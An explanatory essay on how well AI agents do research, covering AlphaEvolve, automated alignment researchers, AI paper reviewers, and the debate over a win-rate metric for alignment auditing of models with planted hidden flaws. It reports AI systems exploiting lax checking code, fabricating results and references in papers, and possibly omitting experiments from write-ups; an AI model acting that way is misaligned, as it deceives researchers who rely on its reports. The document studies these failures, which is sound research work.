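METR's capability update of November 2026 makes the same distinction more generally. AI agents have progressed quickly on work with clear feedback, but their judgement is weaker where feedback is unclear.

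### Where the score was close to the goal

The most convincing successes come from problems where a better score is itself the goal. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better programs. The user supplies a starting program and a scoring function. Language models propose edits to the program, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for more edits.

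AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 scalar multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. The metric was the number of multiplications, and the research goal was to reduce it. Anyone can check the result with algebra, so random seeds, test sets and opinions about novelty hardly matter. On a collection of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

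At Google, AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres. Engineers scored candidate rules in a simulator, using records of past jobs. These scores were a proxy, but Google then put the rule into use and measured the result. The rule recovered about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average, as the simulator had predicted. Amazon's study did not compare its proxy with the outcome that mattered.

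Even in mathematics, the scoring program has to be sound. When Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, they found that it was very good at exploiting errors in their checking code, such as an overly generous tolerance for rounding. They had to fix these checks before they could rely on the scores.

#### Automated alignment researchers

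Two studies from Anthropic come closer to ordinary machine learning research. In April 2026, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave a team of agents the problem of *weak-to-strong* training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. The aim is for the strong model to outperform the weak one, as it would if it had learned from correct labels. The metric is again the share of a gap closed, here the gap between the weak model's score and the strong model's score when trained on correct labels.

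If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the share of the gap recovered is 15/20, or 0.75. Two human researchers spent a week on existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in about five more days.

The agents' best method also worked on new data, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. But when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model and the one Anthropic would have wanted to improve, it produced no statistically significant gain.

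In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported a broader success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour they worked on in small open models, including deception and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

This is the best evidence so far that agents can outdo experts on a research problem that matters beyond its score, since reducing deception is a real goal. Ten separate successes are unlikely to be luck. But the evidence covers only "well-characterized" failures, which people had already recognised, described and found a way to measure. The weak-to-strong result is also a reason to test the new methods on larger models before assuming they work there. And the agents were compared with 28 researchers' ideas, without the researchers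 having the chance to test an idea, see it fail and improve it, as they normally would.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares six of these studies. The human comparison varies as much as the tasks do.

| Study | Feedback during the work | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval | A score for each training run | One successful published method | At most 15% of its gain at similar running time |
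| Shadow evaluations | Comments and ratings from AI reviewers | Two finished papers | Both agents' papers rejected |
| ResearchGym | Scores from experiments | Five published methods | Baseline beaten in 1 of 15 runs with GPT-5 |
| AlphaEvolve | A score for every program | Best known solutions | Improved about a fifth of open mathematics problems |
| Weak-to-strong training | A score for each method | Two researchers working for a week | 0.97 against 0.23 |
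| Ten alignment failures | A measure of each failure | Ideas from 28 researchers | Agents' best methods did better |

In all three successful studies, people had chosen the question and supplied a score that measured something close to what they wanted. That can't fully explain the studies' success, because InnovationEval and ResearchGym also supplied a question and a score.

The processor time needed for each attempt may explain part of the difference. AlphaEvolve can score thousands of programs when each one runs quickly. If one test of a new post-training method takes 50 hours of processor time, 3,000 hours are enough for only 60 tests. An agent with 60 tests needs good judgement about which ideas to try, while an agent with many thousands can rely more on the scores to find the good ones.

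A sorting or scheduling rule can often be improved in small steps, each with a slightly better score, but a new training method may do nothing, or make things worse, until all its parts work together. Fable 5.1 dropped a good method after several bad results. The autoresearch loop would do the same, because it keeps only edits that immediately improve the score.

Some of the gap between the studies' results comes from their different standards. Anthropic compared its agents with a week of work by two people, a much easier target than Epoch AI's standard of a method good enough for a leading conference. Epoch AI's agents might have looked far better against two researchers with a week to invent a post-training method, and Anthropic's might have looked worse against the best weak-to-strong method anyone discovers in the next five years.

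The studies also used different models. ResearchGym's main agent used GPT-5, which was well behind the best models by late 2026. But improvement in models over time can't explain the contrast between InnovationEval and the August study, which appeared within about two months of each other.

METR warns that accounts of AI's contributions to AI research are biased towards successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them. A company that tries its agents on twenty problems has little reason to publish the fifteen on which they made no progress. This objection applies less to AlphaEvolve's mathematical results, because its developers also reported how often it failed to improve on the best known solution. Evaluations can have the opposite bias, because their designers choose problems that they expect to be hard.

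A cleaner experiment would give an agent the same research question twice, with the same model and budget, but provide a good metric only once. Experts would then grade both results by the same standard, without knowing which was which. This would show how much the feedback from the metric contributes to the quality of the research.

### How far scored work can go

Researchers also disagree about how much it matters that agents are weak at open-ended research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect fast progress on problems with a clear score, such as making AI systems cheaper to run, but don't think that this will produce an explosion in AI capabilities. They appeal to *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

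1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose agents can do half the work in a research project a hundred times as fast. The whole project then takes 50.5% of the original time, making it only about twice as fast. If agents can speed up 90% of the work by the same factor, the project is about nine times as fast.

AlphaEvolve made a set of kernels used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, but this cut total training time by only 1%, because the kernels accounted for only about a twentieth of it. Someone who had seen only the kernel speedup would have badly overestimated the effect on training, though even a 1% saving was valuable given what it costs to train such a model.

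The answer depends heavily on f, and nobody knows its value for AI research. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the open-ended skills they tested may not be necessary for rapid progress, since companies might get a long way by improving well-chosen scores. The value of f can also change. When researchers find a good way to measure deception, a problem that used to need open-ended research becomes one that an agent can work on overnight. More of the remaining human work is then choosing problems and making sure the measures are good.

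## Judging research by more than its score

Much of the work of checking a measured gain is routine. Suppose an agent spends a night improving a program that sorts photographs of birds into 50 species. It tries 200 edits, each taking half an hour of processor time, and reports that its best version raises validation accuracy from 80.0% to 84.0%. The table applies seven checks to this invented result and shows the gain that remains after each one.

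| Check | What it catches | Processor time | Gain left (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test set | Luck from choosing among 200 versions on the same photographs | Minutes | 3.2 |
| Repeated seeds | A lucky training run | 10 hours | 2.6 |
| Equal tuning | A neglected baseline | 105 hours | 1.1 |
| Ablations | Changes that do nothing | 20 hours | 1.0 |
| Transfer | A method that suits only one dataset or size of model | 70 hours | 0.9 and 0.8 on new data, 0.2 in a larger model |
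| Several metrics | Costs that accuracy leaves out | 6 hours | 0.6 |
| Independent replication | Errors in the agent's own code | 10 hours, plus a week of someone's time | 0.5 |

The sealed test set has 5,000 photographs that the agent never used. On 600 of them, only one of the two versions is right, the new version on 380 and the baseline on 220. The new version's lead of 160 photographs has a standard error of about √600, or 24, so the choice of photographs can't explain it. This check needs hardly any computing, but someone has to label photographs that nobody may train on.

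Those scores come from a single training run of each version. With ten new seeds each, the two versions average 80.0% and 82.6%. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.6 points, the standard error of the difference is 0.6 × √(2/10), or about 0.27, so the 2.6-point gain is still far too large to be luck.

But the agent tried 200 versions of its own method and none of the baseline. When the baseline also gets 200 trials, with different learning rates and other settings, it reaches 81.5%, and more than half of the remaining gain disappears. This check takes as much compute as the original search, so it is strongly tempting to skip it.

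The new version contains three changes: an extra layer, which the agent described as the main idea in its write-up, a slower start to training, and random cropping of the training photographs. Removing the cropping lowers the validation score by 1.0 points. Removing the slower start lowers it by 0.2 and removing the layer by 0.1, both within the noise. Adding only the cropping to the tuned baseline gives 82.5%, so the extra layer contributes nothing detectable. Removing one change at a time can be misleading if two changes have the same effect, because the score then drops little when either one is removed alone.

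The cropping also helps on two other photo datasets. For a model that takes ten times as long to train, the researchers can run only five seeds per method, and they measure a gain of 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.3. The benefit of cropping may have disappeared or only shrunk. Halving the standard error would take four times as many runs, or 200 hours in total.

Other metrics show that cropping makes training 25% longer and lowers accuracy on the ten rarest species from 62% to 58%. If the baseline also trains for 25% longer, it reaches 81.9%, which leaves cropping with a gain of 0.6 points. More runs can't settle whether that gain justifies losing four points on the rarest species. Adding metrics also adds false positives. Testing 20 metrics at a 5% significance threshold produces one false positive on average when there are no real differences.

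Finally, another group writes its own code from the agent's description and finds a gain of 0.5 points. Only this check would catch a mistake that all the earlier runs shared, such as a bug that lets test photographs into the training data. Outsiders often lack the material to check an agent's work closely. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 systems, found that code was available for 83% of them, but seeds or records of runs for only 38%.

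The checks took more than twice as much processor time as the search. The gain that remains after them is small and has a known cause, but it isn't a discovery, because researchers have trained image classifiers on random crops for well over a decade. None of the seven checks would reveal that, though a reviewer who knows the field would notice it at once.

### AI reviewers

Expert reviewers are scarce, so researchers have built AI reviewers. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 201 open-ended research tasks from workshops at machine learning conferences and uses language models to grade agents' work against detailed criteria. The grades agreed well with those of expert reviewers. The agents wrote coherent, well-structured papers, but in about 80% of cases the experimental results were made up or invalid.

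A reviewer who reads only the paper can easily miss this. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference seeing the code makes. In their set-up, ResearchArena, three agents wrote 117 papers on 13 computer science topics, at about $9 per paper. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an existing tool, scored the papers from the text alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs, and the researchers inspected all the papers by hand.

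A text-only reviewing tool gave papers by Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, an average score of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference (5.42). To check these scores, Zhang and colleagues gave the tool 200 human papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers an average of 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones, but the tool scored them only 0.25 points higher. Its comments amounted to acceptance for 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones.

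ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions. Among the papers the tool would accept, the share that ICLR also accepts is therefore

0.32 × 0.76 ÷ (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.52) = 41%

so a favourable review raises a paper's chances only from 32% to 41%. The comparison of score gaps is a little unfair to the tool, because the human scores helped to decide which papers got in.

Scores fell for all three agents once the reviewers could see the code and logs. The lower rows of the table show the share of papers in which the researchers found each fault by hand.

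| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the text alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or settings that don't match the code and logs | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Judged on the text alone, Claude Code's papers looked clearly better than Codex's, but when the evidence was also considered, the two were almost equal. Codex rarely made anything up. It tended to run small pilot studies and honestly describe them as such, but these don't establish much. Far more powerful hardware didn't consistently improve its work on the machine learning topics, so the main weakness was probably experimental design. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.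 The agents used models from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

Even with access to the code, the AI reviewers were more generous than people would have been, partly because they gave credit for honest negative results. They may have been right to do so, at least when the experiment was large enough to be informative.

Other systems check papers against their code automatically. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, which reads the code and runs it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tested an AI auditor by planting faults in research records. The auditor caught all 23 claims that cited a nonexistent experiment, but only 22% of "orphan" experiments, which had no connection to any claim. This gap is worrying because an agent may deliberately leave an experiment out of its paper.

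### How far experts agree

Researchers usually judge AI reviewers against human reviewers, who often disagree. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees made different decisions on 23% of them, and each rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. If each committee had chosen papers at random, accepting as many as it actually did, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

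These figures give a fairer standard for judging the Stanford tool. A second NeurIPS committee would accept about 50% of the papers the first accepted and 15% of those it rejected. The tool accepted 76% of the papers ICLR accepted and 52% of those ICLR rejected. A second committee is far from reliable, but its approval is much stronger evidence than the tool's.

Experts agree even less about research that nobody has done yet. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before the discussion and 49% afterwards, when guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements in which researchers reported strong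 confidence.

Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time across the 92 pairs. A more conventional calculation gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures overstate how well experts agree about proposals in general, because every pair was one in which a researcher thought one proposal was clearly better.

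Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, matching the experts' choices 60% of the time. This is weaker evidence of ability than it seems. With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would also score about 60% on average.

Fable 5's score probably isn't all luck, though. It reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

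In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the people had talked to each other and the models had not. One of the study's researchers agreed that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the study's timetable of six minutes of reading and four of discussion. More time might improve both the human and the AI judgements.

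Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents, scored near chance at judging safety proposals. It would be unwise to let any of the 19 models in the study choose between such proposals on its own.

AI judges can also agree with each other for the wrong reasons. *TIGER* (2026) trained models to predict which research ideas a particular judge would prefer. With two human researchers as judges, a model trained on one's ratings predicted the other's preferences about 75% of the time, almost as often as it predicted the first's. Models trained on the ratings of three AI systems predicted the two researchers' preferences only 46 to 67% of the time, but a model trained on Gemini 3.7's ratings predicted Claude Haiku's preferences 91% of the time. Two people are a very small sample, but the result is a good reason not to treat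 a unanimous panel of AI reviewers as several independent opinions.

Scores from human or AI reviewers are also proxies. They measure what a few readers think of a paper after spending limited time on it. An agent that rewrites its paper until the score rises is optimising the score just as it would optimise accuracy, and it can usually raise the score more easily by writing clearer prose than by running a better experiment. In the shadow evaluations, about fifteen rounds of revision in response to AI reviewers still produced two papers that the human experts rejected.

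### Agents that build their own tests

An agent starting on a new problem needs a score to work with, and so far people have usually supplied it. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether agents can build one themselves. Nine agents each had three hours, $100 for their own inference and $100 for trial runs. Each had to write a cheap test of at least 100 questions that would rank AI models in the same order as 14 established benchmarks of coding, professional work and reasoning. Most of those benchmarks are far more expensive to run.

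While they worked, the agents could see results for four models on six of the benchmarks. The other nine models' results and the other eight benchmarks stayed hidden. The measure was *pairwise agreement*, the share of model pairs that the new test and the benchmark rank in the same order. If a benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and the new test ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two of the three pairs, or 67%.

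The best test, by Grok 4.7, reached about 75%. Guessing would give 50%, and disagreement among the benchmarks limits any single test to 91%. A much simpler test, made of 120 questions that the researchers drew at random from public sources with fixed quotas for each source, reached 68%. Only four of the eight agent-built tests that ran to completion beat this on the same models. The money for the ninth agent's test ran out before it had scored all the models.

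The agents made familiar mistakes. Fable 5.1's test matched the actual scores on the visible benchmarks most closely, but fell behind Grok's on the sealed ones. Grok chose its question weights to reproduce the few results it could see, which put almost all the weight for professional work on 6 of its 20 questions. When Zhang and colleagues weighted Grok's questions equally, its scores for coding and professional work matched the benchmarks better.

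Each agent made only one attempt, so the differences between agents may be partly luck. The larger limitation is that people had already decided what the 14 benchmarks should measure, and the agents had to find a way to measure the same things with fewer resources. In a field without trusted benchmarks, an agent would have to decide what to measure, and nobody could grade the result by pairwise agreement.

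### The dispute over alignment auditing

Alignment auditing, which examines AI models for hidden goals and bad habits such as flattering users or cheating on tests, has no trusted benchmark. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposed a metric for the field. Researchers train a model to have a secret flaw, and an AI agent investigates the model many times. The agent's *win rate* is the share of attempts in which it finds the flaw. To test a new tool, researchers give it to the agent and measure how much the win rate changes.

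Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wants auditing researchers to see their job as building tools that raise a score on a standard set of tests. People who design model architectures already have such a measure, perplexity. Without one, Marks argues, newcomers don't know what to work on, and the field can't tell which methods deserve more effort. A few leading researchers end up setting the direction, and they disagree with each other. Most projects get no clear feedback until other people react to the finished paper.

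Richard Ngo replied in the comments that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms, because great scientific advances bring new ways of describing the world that existing metrics can't compare with the old ones. If physicists had chosen a number to improve after Galileo, Ngo argued, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they couldn't have known which number mattered. He also thought it healthy that newcomers are unsure what to work on, since the field is confusing. He argued that young researchers should learn to judge research for themselves instead of optimising somebody else's proxy, and that a bad metric is worse than none because it leads them away from learning this.

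Marks and Ngo agree that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" and that researchers should seek insight. Marks thinks that one of the best ways to prove an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can, as physicists did when they built the atomic bomb. Ngo doesn't deny this, but points out that people can rarely name the problem before they have the insight. For example, predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would solve was about as hard as inventing the theory.

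Marks and Ngo disagree about whether anyone in the field can recognise a good metric in advance. Marks believes they can and that the win rate has roughly the right form, and he wants critics to explain what is wrong with this specific metric. If Ngo is right, the details of the metric hardly matter, because nobody can yet write a test for the discoveries that alignment most needs.

Other commenters criticised the details. Ryan Greenblatt mainly worried that the test models would be too unlike the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so an agent can often uncover what they are hiding just by prompting them in different ways, which may not work on more capable systems. Fabien Roger expected most tools to find a given flaw either almost always or almost never. If so, raising the success rate from 50% to 60% would matter much less than finding a tool that solves a case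 on which all the others fail, and most of the value would come from building hard cases.

Hard cases take a lot of work to make. Marks estimated that the best existing one had taken the equivalent of 8 to 12 months of one person's work, though a similar one might now take 1.5 to 3 months. It was also the only high-quality case of its kind, so Marks's team had to both develop and test their agents on it, which Marks called "a massive no-no".

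A score is easiest to justify where people already know what failure looks like. Anthropic gave this as a reason for letting agents work on ten known alignment failures, arguing that because fixes are tested against a benchmark, an agent can't slip an error past a fallible human judge. But people choose the benchmark, and if they choose badly, the agent will get the wrong answer every time, with no later judgement to correct it. *Progress over Points*, by Jin and colleagues, proposes using a benchmark whose goal is already a goal of science. That isn't possible here, because catching planted flaws matters only if it helps to catch real ones.

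Marks suggests testing for that with flaws that came to light only after a company had released a model, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. If tools that raise the win rate on planted flaws also help agents find real ones, the metric will have passed a test that its designers didn't write. The agents would have to run on models whose training data contained no reports of the flaw, because an auditor who already suspects the answer can usually confirm it easily.
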